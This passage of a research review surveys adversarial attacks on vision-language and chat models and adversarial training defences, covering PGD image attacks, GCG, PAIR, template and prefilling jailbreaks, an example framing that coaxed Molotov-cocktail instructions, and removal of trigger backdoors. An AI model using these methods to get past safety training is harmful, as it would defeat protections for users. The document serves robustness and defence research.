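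Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, introduced in *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), had far more adversarial training. Its developers trained a new encoder from scratch on attacked web pictures, then attacked the pictures again while teaching the whole model to answer questions. McDonald and colleagues give the training budget as 8/255 throughout, but Wang and colleagues report using 4/255 for the first two of three encoder stages. They used 8/255 only for the last stage, which had about 2% of the training samples, and for the question training. The encoder is also larger than LLaVA's and learned from different data, so adversarial training is not the only difference between the two models.

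On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures, the three models score 0.0%, 23.0% and 61.0% under white-box attack at 4/255.

### How many steps it takes to break each model

In the main experiment, the model sees a picture of an object, such as a ball, and has to name its shape in one word. A white-box PGD attacker alters the picture to get a chosen wrong answer, such as "Cube". The protected version of the prompt tells the model to trust the text if the two disagree, then states up to five times that the ball is round. None of the three models was trained in long reasoning, so the extra computation comes from the longer prompt.

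The table shows the number of PGD steps before the model gave the attacker's answer, averaged over attacks on the colour, shape and texture of objects in four pictures. The attacker stopped after 100 steps.

| Model | 16/255, no instruction | 16/255, five repeats | 64/255, no instruction | 64/255, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 (undefended) | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
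| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | unbroken | unbroken | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At 64/255, the five repeats add 1.2 steps for LLaVA, 2.5 for FARE and 37.8 for Delta2, so the gap widens as predicted. Delta2's gain is much larger than the standard errors of its two averages, which are about 8 steps each. FARE's gain of 8.4 steps at 16/255 is less certain, because each average has a standard error of about 7.

The successful attacks also look different. LLaVA gave the wrong shape after changes that look like noise and leave the ball round. The attacker had to make the ball look like a cube to break Delta2, and like a more convincing cube when the protective instruction was in place.

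Some of Delta2's gain may come from prompt length alone. When McDonald and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with random tokens, the number of steps needed to break Delta2 on one picture at 64/255 still rose from 15.5 to 27.5. The rise was smaller and less regular than with the real sentence.

A bigger limitation is that the repeated sentence contains the right answer, so a model could say "round" without looking at the picture. The experiment therefore tests only whether an attacked picture can override a written answer, not whether a model can use reasoning to work out what the picture shows.

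### Does a small budget rescue the undefended model?

McDonald and colleagues say that at 16/255 even LLaVA, which had no adversarial training, benefits from the extra computation. This would support the idea that undefended models can withstand low-budget attacks. But LLaVA's gain from the five repeats is about the same at 16/255 (1.3 steps) as at 64/255 (1.2 steps), a budget four times as large.

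The paper's appendix repeats the experiment with a slightly different prompt and adds a budget of 8/255. At that budget, LLaVA broke after 6.0 steps with no instruction, 13.3 with three repeats and 10.0 with five. FARE went from 63.0 steps to 86.3 with five repeats, and Delta2 stayed unbroken. In the same run, five repeats gave LLaVA 4.0 extra steps at 8/255, 3.1 at 16/255 and 3.3 at 64/255. The benefit may be slightly larger at the smallest budget, mostly because of the peak at three repeats, which has a standard error of 3.0. The benefit hardly matters in practice, since an attacker who can run six gradient steps can usually run thirteen.

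A budget of 8/255 isn't small for an undefended model. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-v1.5 at 2/255, its accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 74.5% to 2.9%. If this model can withstand a thorough attack over some range of budgets, most of that range must lie below 2/255, and the step-count experiments didn't test budgets that low.

The attack's step size, which McDonald and colleagues give as 0.1, may also hide differences between budgets. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is about 26/255, so a single step would exceed the whole budget of 16/255 and the search would be very coarse. Withstanding 100 such steps would be weak evidence that Delta2 is robust.

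Wang and colleagues ran much longer attacks, of 5,000 steps, which tried to make each model print one of six exact sentences. At 16/255, these attacks succeeded in all 60 attempts on the undefended LLaVA and in 2 of 60 on Delta2. They also succeeded every time on the undefended model at 4/255. A version of FARE trained at 4/255 resisted every attempt at that budget, but the attacks succeeded 65% of the time at 16/255, four times the budget used in its training.

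### An instruction that helps only the most robust model

In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues used a picture of baseball players with an insult written on it. The attacker changed the picture by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat the insult, and the protective instruction told the model not to let text in the picture influence its answer. The researchers started the model's reply with a correct description of the players, then measured the loss on the attacker's text. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce that text.

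After 300 steps, the instruction raised Delta2's loss from 12.4 without it to 21.1 with it, while FARE's loss barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.2. LLaVA did worse with the instruction, because the attack then succeeded outright. Each average comes from only two runs.

The result fits the hypothesis but depends on the set-up. Without the ready-made start to the reply, the instruction made no model more robust. When the reply began with random tokens, the instruction raised Delta2's loss only from 11.3 to 12.3. A loss of 12.4 already means the model gives the attacker's text a probability of at most about four in a million, so the instruction increased a safety margin that was already large enough.

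Loss can also overstate an attack's success. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B until its loss on a false caption was nearly zero, but the model still described the picture correctly when it wrote freely. The loss for each word is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier words of the false caption, and a model writing freely may never write those words. The step counts are better evidence because they require the model to give the attacker's answer.

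### Step-by-step answers on Attack-Bard

McDonald and colleagues then returned to Attack-Bard's 200 pictures. Each model had to choose among 30 labels, either immediately or after describing the picture in detail.

| Model | Clean, at once | Clean, step by step | Attacked, at once | Attacked, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 (undefended) | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
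| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Step-by-step answers gained LLaVA 13 attacked pictures, FARE 19 and Delta2 22. At the 0.01 threshold they chose, the gain was statistically significant for FARE and Delta2 but not for LLaVA. This contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because LLaVA's p-value was 0.042, which would have passed the more common threshold of 0.05.

Step-by-step reasoning raised LLaVA's accuracy by 12.5 points on clean pictures but only 6.5 on attacked ones, while the other two models gained about as much on attacked pictures as on clean ones. Even with reasoning, LLaVA scored 44.5% on attacked pictures, well below the 56.0% that FARE reached without it. Retraining the encoder, which takes little compute, added 18 points on attacked pictures, nearly three times the gain from reasoning.

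The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLaVA, because its encoder is a version of CLIP, one of the three encoders that Dong, Chen and colleagues attacked to make these pictures. Attacks built on ordinary image classifiers also transfer poorly to adversarially trained ones. An attacker who expected FARE or Delta2 would build the pictures differently and probably do better.

Two much larger undefended models did no better, though their scores aren't comparable with those in the table because they had to choose among 1,000 labels. Working step by step raised Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's score on attacked pictures from 27.0% to 27.5%, a gain of one picture, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's from 13.0% to 18.0%. On clean pictures, it raised their scores by 5.0 and 10.5 points, respectively.

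In a small demonstration of this failure, McDonald and colleagues had each of the three smaller models describe an attacked picture of an American coot, a black water bird, and then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the subject from the description alone. LLaVA missed the bird and described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. Delta2 described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered wrongly at low effort but correctly at high effort. Across the whole set, more reasoning did not improve Claude's accuracy when it worked from LLaVA's descriptions.

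### Making a reasoning model's encoder robust first

The most direct test used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues compared the original with a version whose encoder they had retrained by the FARE method, forcing both to reason for a set number of tokens. Raising that number into the thousands significantly improved accuracy on attacked pictures only for the retrained version. For one picture of a weevil, the insect's snout came up 28 times in the retrained version's reasoning but only four times in the original's, which described the snout as absent and ended in the wrong answer.

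This is the best evidence that reasoning and adversarial training work together, because the extra computation is real reasoning and the two versions differ only in how the encoder was trained. But the appendix complicates the idea that robust models always gain more from reasoning. The researchers tried several training budgets, and the version they feature came from a run at 12/255, stopped halfway. With a smaller budget, 4/255, the model started out more accurate on attacked pictures but gained little from reasoning. They suggest that training had already provided most of the available gain. If so, reasoning and adversarial training are partly substitutes.

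An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) found that answering step by step protects models slightly against adversarial images. They then designed images that make a model skip its reasoning, and these worked much better than ordinary attacks. Zaremba and colleagues found that a text prompt could similarly get o1-mini to think less.

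### Later tests by other groups

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) did not set out to test the hypothesis, but one result in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* supports it. They added text to the prompt, such as a warning that someone might have altered the picture. Under a strong attack at 8/255, this barely helped the undefended LLaVA but further protected models with robust encoders. Longer reasoning also did little for undefended models in *PDA* (2026), which suggests that it can't restore visual details the attack has distorted and may even build on false ones.

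Another of Malik and colleagues' results conflicts with the hypothesis. At answering time, they added random noise to each picture before giving it to the undefended model. Its accuracy under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, which gained much less from the noise. Noise probably helped the undefended model more because an attack on an undefended encoder depends on a precise pattern, which noise breaks up without hiding the object. The protection held against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies, but not against a fully adaptive one. The hypothesis therefore seems to apply to defences that rely on the model following instructions or reasoning, rather than to all defences at answering time.

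They also found that the encoder has to be made robust first. When they adversarially trained an undefended LLaVA directly, its average accuracy on clean questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and its accuracy under strong attack was zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried this and describe the resulting model as completely crashed. When the model already had a robust encoder, the same kind of training raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%.

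Robust models lose some accuracy on clean pictures, and the loss seems to be largest on fine details. On questions about text in pictures, FARE's encoder at 2/255 lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 37.1% to 31.9%. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests, the undefended LLaVA scored 46.1% on such questions and Delta2 scored 38.9%. A version with Delta2's encoder but ordinary question training scored 45.1%, so most of the loss came from the second round of adversarial training. That round also raised VQAv2 accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, so a developer who expects attacks may accept the lower accuracy on clean pictures.

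Frontier models are still vulnerable to altered images. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, built attacks on public models and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two OpenAI models do show some progress. The group's previous attack succeeded against them only 40% of the time, compared with more than 90% against GPT-4o, but the improved attack raised the rate by about 20 percentage points. An attacker without access to the weights can still fool these models more often than not, despite their ability to reason at length and any changes the companies have made to their image encoders.

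## Language models: attack effort against training effort

Text has no counterpart to ε, so researchers who study language models tend to measure the attacker's effort, in minutes of a person's time or in computation, and to ask how much training it takes to increase that effort.

### Minutes of human work

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the effort of human attackers in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). One language model proposed the next sentence of a short story, and a second model was meant to filter out any sentence in which a character might get hurt. The attackers were paid contractors, who had to write an injury that the filter would let through.

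The team collected attacks in three rounds. Contractors first wrote them unaided, then GPT-3 reworded those attacks, and finally contractors wrote more using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new filter on everything collected so far.

Before adversarial training, contractors needed 20 minutes on average to get an injurious passage past the filter, or 13 with the tool. Afterwards they needed 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. Results on ordinary stories hardly changed. Both the first filter and the last missed two of 2,447 injurious passages, and both rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones.

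Later that year the team published a much less favourable account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in which Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), says that the filter was not robust. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. Much of the measured gain may have come from the filter learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks, without getting better at recognising injuries. Many contractors had reused a few simple tactics, and the team had updated the filter only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so the doubled times may show only that those tactics had stopped working.

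### Programs instead of people

Automated attacks let a developer update the model far more often. Howe and colleagues used them on two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models were all trained on the same set of about 300 billion tokens, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. Once converted into classifiers, they have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models are more capable and were trained on far more data. Those in the study have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

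The classifiers had six tasks: recognising spam, telling whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. Most of the results come from the classifiers, because their tasks have clear right answers and even very small models do well on most of them.

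All three attacks add meaningless text to the end of the input. RandomToken tries random tokens until the attack succeeds. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a white-box attack that uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for single tokens, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. BEAST is a black-box attack that builds its text one token at a time, keeping several candidates at each step. Howe and colleagues ran BEAST with settings that made it faster but weaker than usual.

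### Size without adversarial training

On film reviews, a short GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers also resisted attacks somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

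Reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training, give similar results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and apparently no adversarial training. Attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often against larger models, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

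Refusing harmful requests was the only task on which every increase in model size helped. The Qwen2.5 chat models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each example of it. That is plausible, but they did not compare chat models with and without safety training, so the cause could be something else about the larger models.

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than size. Whichever model and attack Howe and colleagues chose, more compute brought more success, and the increase was smooth. They fitted it with

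p / (1 − p) = B · Cᵃ

where p is the attack success rate, C is the attack compute, and B and a are constants for each model. The left-hand side is the odds of success. Suppose a is 1 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time, so that the odds are 1 to 99. Ten times the compute makes the odds 10 to 99, a success rate of about 9%, and a hundred times the compute brings it to about 50%. A smaller a means that the attacker gains less from each increase. Larger models usually had a smaller a, though BEAST on spam was an exception.

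Low-budget attacks rarely succeed against undefended models, but the success rate rises smoothly with attack compute, so there is no threshold below which a model is safe. An attacker who uses little compute on each input can still expect to succeed occasionally by trying many inputs.

### A few rounds of training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds, using Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion.

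1. Attack 200 examples from the training set, using the model as it now stands, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean training set together. At most 800 come from the pool, and recent attacks and those with a high loss are the likeliest to be drawn.
3. Train the model on the 1,000 examples, then start again with a slightly stronger attack.

Attacked examples make up 200 of the 1,000 in the first round and 800 from the fourth round on. This loop reuses old attacks, unlike the image method of Mądry and colleagues, which discards each batch. GCG needs a lot of computation to find an adversarial input, so reusing attacks saves a lot. The attack grows from 8 search steps in the early rounds to 64 at the end, because a fixed attack would soon stop finding adversarial inputs.

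Five rounds of adversarial training, using only 1,000 attacked examples, cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers typically lose several points. One likely reason is that ten junk tokens at the end of an email are easy to tell apart from the email itself, so the model can learn to discount them without ignoring useful text.

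Howe and colleagues also report results for attacks that use a fixed share of pretraining compute, which for Pythia means the same number of attack steps at every model size. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it.

A filter that rejects strange-looking text would need less compute than adversarial training, but it may not work. Howe and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, before and after BEAST attacks on 21 examples. The peak value rose in only two of them, because the original texts already contained passages that were just as odd. Any cut-off would have let attacks through or blocked many legitimate messages.

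### Attacks that differ from those in training

A real attacker might use a different attack from the developer's or put the text somewhere the developer doesn't expect. The table shows how well protection carried over when Howe and colleagues changed one thing at a time.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Did protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Yes, at every size |
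| GCG | BEAST | Yes, at every size |
| RandomToken | GCG | Partly: small models went from above 95% attack success to below 75%, and large ones gained less |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG placed 90% of the way through | Mostly for large models; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start of the text | Not reliably at any size |

Training on a strong attack protected models from a weaker one, but much less protection carried over in the other direction. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models gain more from training on RandomToken because it teaches a simple lesson, to treat strange text at the end of the input as suspicious, while correcting the large models' remaining mistakes requires a subtler one.

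The position of the adversarial text mattered more than the search method. GCG produced the text in both tests, but large models kept most of their protection when it was moved slightly forward, and no model was reliably protected when it was moved to the start. This fits the domain account well, since every attack in training came at the end of the input. Howe and colleagues tested the start position only once for each model because it takes much more computation, so the exact figures are uncertain.

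An attacker who can choose where to put the adversarial text would put it at the start. The success rates below 5% therefore apply only to a narrow threat model, and a developer would have to vary the position during training to claim much more. Larger models coped better with a moderate change in position, but only after adversarial training.

### The offence-defence slope

If the developer spends more on adversarial training, the attacker can respond by spending more on each attack. To compare the two, Howe and colleagues worked out how much attack compute it takes to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of training. They plotted both on logarithmic scales, where a straight line of slope s means

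attack compute needed = k · (training compute)ˢ

with k a constant for each model size. If s is 1, doubling the training compute forces the attacker to double too. If s is 0.5, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much, and a developer who spends a hundred times as much makes attacks only ten times as expensive.

On spam, the slope was below 1 for every model, so the attacker does better than before when both sides double their compute. The slope was even less favourable to the developer when the attacker used a different attack or placed the text elsewhere.

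The comparison improves for the developer as models grow. Howe and colleagues tested nine Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and found that when developers spend the same share of pretraining compute on defence, an attacker has to spend a larger share on each attack against a larger model. If that trend continued, attacks on a large enough model would eventually take more compute than the defence. But no model in the study reached that point, and the results for each model on its own still favour the attacker, so the projection depends on the trend continuing at larger sizes.

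A slope below 1 may also be less bad for the developer than it sounds, because the developer trains the model once, while the attacker spends compute on each input. Adversarial training that uses 0.1% of pretraining compute takes as much compute as a thousand attacks that each use a millionth of pretraining compute. If far more than a thousand people attack the model, the developer may use less compute than they do in total. But an attacker who needs only one success, on any input, can expect one in every 50 attempts when 2% of attacks succeed.

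The slope also comes from only one training method. GCG takes a lot of compute to produce each training example, and attacks on a model's internal representations take less. Howe and colleagues suggest that training on those attacks might shift the balance in the developer's favour, but they did not test this.

### How training costs grow with model size

Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because each round uses more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) quantifies this using their released data. Canale publicly registered the method and decision rule before looking at any results, which rules out choosing the analysis that gives the most striking answer.

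The question was how much compute it takes to bring the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack down to 10% or less. The rate also had to stay there at the next check, with clean accuracy within two points of where it started. On spam, for eight Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, the answer was

training compute needed ∝ N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large needs 10^0.60, or about four times, as much adversarial training. Pretraining it takes ten times as much compute, because every Pythia model read the same amount of text. The share of the budget that goes to defence therefore falls to about two fifths of what it was. An exponent of 1 would have kept the share constant, and a higher one would have made it grow until it crowded out everything else.

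The largest of these models is about 340 times the size of the smallest. According to the fitted curve, it needed roughly 33 times as much compute for adversarial training, but as a share of pretraining compute this fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, so a model ten times larger needs between 2.6 and 6 times as much compute for adversarial training.

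These amounts of compute are far above the 0.001% of pretraining compute that Howe and colleagues report for the training that cut attack success on spam from 50% to under 10%. The difference may arise because the two tests used attacks of different strength. But the 0.001% may also be an error, because training compute in their offence-defence plot runs from around 0.01% to 1% of pretraining. They may have meant a fraction of 0.001, which is 0.1%.

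The exponent held up fairly well when Canale varied the analysis. It was 0.58 with a target of 5% and 0.47 with a target of 20%. It was 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word length, although the range for word length was too wide to satisfy the registered rule. Training on RandomToken, a weak attack, gave no exponent because no model at any stage got GCG below the 10% target.

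A bigger problem is that Howe and colleagues did not train all sizes in the same way. To keep total compute similar, they gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest only 5. In each case the attack grew from weak to strong over the full run, so the small models spent many rounds on weak attacks. This probably made defending them seem to take more compute than necessary, and so made the exponent too low. The four smallest models did share one schedule, and among them the exponent was 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion. There was also a hint that the compute needed rises faster at the larger sizes, though it fell just short of statistical significance.

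Canale's exponent and the offence-defence slope are compatible because the first holds the number of attack steps fixed, while the second lets the attacker keep adding steps. The developer of a larger model can use a smaller share of the budget to defend against a fixed attack, but the developer of any given model falls behind an attacker who matches every increase in training. Neither result shows whether any amount of training would be enough, whereas the scaling law for image classifiers predicted a ceiling on robust accuracy.

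### What it costs to break a chat model

The classifiers show the effect of adversarial training under controlled conditions, but most attackers are interested in chat models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the arithmetic operations needed to break a chat model, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work it takes to break it. Counting queries instead would miss large differences in effort, because one step of GCG can take a hundred times as many operations as a single question to the model.

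For each attack they plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average number of operations spent per request. The price of an attack is the point at which half of the requests have succeeded. They compared three kinds of attack, with up to ten queries per request:

- GCG, the gradient search that Howe and colleagues used.
- PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure.
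- Templates, which wrap the request in one of a few standard disguises chosen at random.

The main test compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, that its developers released from each stage of training. The base model has had only pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate good answers, including refusals. Preference training teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones, and reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program can check. The table gives the computation required in trillions of operations, and the last column shows how many of 200 kinds of harmful request succeeded within ten template queries.

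| Stage of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | Templates | Success of templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 11 | 9 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Not reached | Not reached | 52 | 50% |
| Preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 | 90% |

Breaking the finished model takes about nine times as much effort as breaking the base model with GCG, but less than three times as much with templates. But the finished model is easier to break than the intermediate version produced by supervised fine-tuning. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference training overfits to data containing few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers may weaken the model's tendency to refuse. A developer who tested only the intermediate version would overestimate how hard it is to break the model that users get.

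The "not reached" result is weaker than it looks, because ten steps is very short for GCG. Howe and colleagues used 128 in their tests. The compute figure for the base model is also hard to interpret, because by the paper's own formula a single GCG step against a model of this size takes about 200 trillion operations, more than three times the 59 trillion in the table. The large increase for GCG is therefore less certain than the smaller one for templates. An automatic judge classified replies as harmful or not, so some of the success rates will also be slightly off.

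Even the most demanding attacks take little computing time in practice. Running ten GCG steps on all 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took 30 to 60 minutes for the whole set, or under 20 seconds per request. A ninefold increase in these times would probably not deter an attacker who has a use for the answer.

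Increasing model size raised the compute needed for some attacks more than for others. GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the Qwen2.5 chat model with 7 billion parameters as against the one with 0.5 billion, mostly because each step takes about 14 times as many operations. The larger model was also somewhat harder to break, with GCG's success rate falling from 99% to 73%. Template attacks needed less than three times as much compute against the larger model and still succeeded 94% of the time.

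An attacker can save some compute by searching for an attack on a small model and then using it on a large one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues built GCG attacks on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, only 15% of the requests succeeded, and running more steps on the small model hardly raised this figure.

The closest thing to adversarial training in the paper is Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B whose developers used reinforcement learning on adversarially worded harmful requests. The training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% of requests, but made little difference to template attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% to 83%. It made the model more vulnerable to GCG, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Attack effort also varied about fivefold between subjects, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

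Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to the training data. The training attacks were in natural language, while GCG finds strings of tokens that no person would write. That explains why the training didn't help, but not why it made the model easier to attack.

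## Training chat models on attacks against their internal representations

GCG, the gradient search for attack text, is too slow to repeat from scratch for every training example, because each step runs the model on hundreds of candidates. GCG takes about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to find one adversarial input against a chat model with 7 billion parameters, according to *HarmBench*, a set of tests for attacks on chat models (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024).

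R2D2 saves training time by building on attacks it has already found. It keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight, strengthens their attacks with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trains the model to refuse them. Every 50 steps, it restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Finding 4,000 attacks from scratch would take about 1,300 processor hours, while the whole R2D2 run took 128.

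GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which rewords requests.

### Moving the embeddings instead of the words

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. An attacker can change those numbers directly in small gradient steps, as with the pixel colours of an image. The altered embedding usually matches no real token, so nobody could type such an attack into a chat window. Developers use these attacks only for training, in the hope that the training also protects the model against attacks made of real words.

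Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) built two training methods on this idea in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Their attack takes ten gradient steps and moves each token's embedding by at most ε, which they set to 5–30% of the typical length of an embedding, depending on the model. By their count, one attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for one R2D2 update.

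Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

−½ log p(r | x + δ) + ½ log p(h | x + δ) − log p(a | u)

averaged over the training data. Here x is a harmful request and δ is the change to its embeddings, chosen to make a harmful answer h as likely as possible. The refusal r is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The last term uses an ordinary request u and a good answer a, with no attack. The first term therefore rewards refusing under attack, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third keeps the model useful. Seven of every eight training examples are ordinary requests.

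The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of h from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand lowers the loss as much as raising the probability of r from one in a hundred to certainty. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and models that were trained too far on it stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off beyond which reducing the probability of h further barely lowers the loss.

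The other method, CAPO, does not use ordinary requests. It measures how much the probabilities of r and h have changed from the original model and trains towards a fixed gap between the two changes. Once the model reaches that gap, training no longer pushes it further from the original.

Training on the same refusals without attacks hardly helped. For Gemma-2B, it lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 percentage points, or one request in 40. CAPO with attacks lowered it by 52.5 points, so the protection comes from the attacks, not from additional training on refusals.

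Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 takes at least 299 times as much compute as CAT in total. That figure assumes R2D2 runs for 2,000 steps, four times as many as Mazeika and colleagues report, but CAT needs far less compute even at the lower step count. At 3.2 seconds per update, a typical CAT run of 780 updates takes about 42 minutes on one A100.

### Attacks on deeper layers

Latent adversarial training attacks the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. If x is the input, δ is the perturbation, f is the early layers and g is the rest, CAT trains on g(f(x + δ)), while latent adversarial training uses g(f(x) + δ).

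In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed training models on attacks against their internal representations to guard against failures that developers have not foreseen. A model's later layers represent concepts more abstractly than its input does. A small change to those representations might trigger a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows what text would trigger it. The researchers' attack was untargeted, which means that any wrong output counted as a success.

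On ImageNet, this gave a clearly better balance of clean accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks than attacking the images did. On Redwood Research's injury-detection data, it beat attacking embeddings by only about 1% on the combined measure.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the attack targeted: it changes the model's hidden states at four depths, with a separate limit on the change at each, to make a specific harmful answer likely. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, while a separate loss term keeps answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's. Training on untargeted attacks protected models about as well against some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) but much less against others.

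The best evidence for attacking hidden states during training comes from backdoors, where someone has trained a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove five backdoors without using the triggers. They scored the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. With one trigger present, the score was −6.95 at first, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 when they added latent attacks. The latent attacks improved the result for all five triggers. But Casper and colleagues found settings in which adversarial training, latent or not, made a language model more responsive to its backdoor.

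### The results of 2024

The table compares models before and after training, using whichever reported attack succeeded most often after training. MT-Bench is a test in which a language model grades answers out of 10. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | Attack | Attack success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
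| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | PAIR | 87.5% → 60.0% | 7.3 → 5.7 | 100% → 42.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | PAIR | 87.5% → 10.0% | 7.3 → 5.5 | 100% → 99% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | PAIR | 90.0% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | PAIR | 40.0% → 40.0% | 8.1 → 7.4 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | Worked examples | 85.0% → 17.5% | 8.1 → 7.5 | 97.5% → 90% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent | Prefilling | 48.8% → 6.8% | 8.4 → 8.3 | 100% → 99.8% |

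The "worked examples" attack fills the prompt with 64 cases of a model agreeing to a request. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, so the model only has to continue it.

The R2D2 row is not a strict before-and-after comparison, because R2D2 started from the same base model as Zephyr, not from Zephyr itself. Xhonneux and colleagues give PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 60% in their table and 40% in their text. They also label the table's second row CAPO but treat it as CAT in the text.

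CAT's results vary a lot between models. It protected Zephyr well against PAIR but did little for Mistral and nothing for Phi-3. It helped all three models against GCG, reducing the attack's success rate on Mistral from 87.5% to 17.5%.

The latent result comes from a different set of harmful and harmless requests, so it may not be the best even though it looks that way. Ordinary refusal training also produced part of the gain, and by itself reduced the success rate of prefilling to 13.5%. The final model combined refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and hidden states, so the table can't show how much attacking the hidden states contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues also broke this model with hand-written prompts. One successful prompt mentioned a school history lesson, asked about the history of Molotov cocktails and then asked how to make one.

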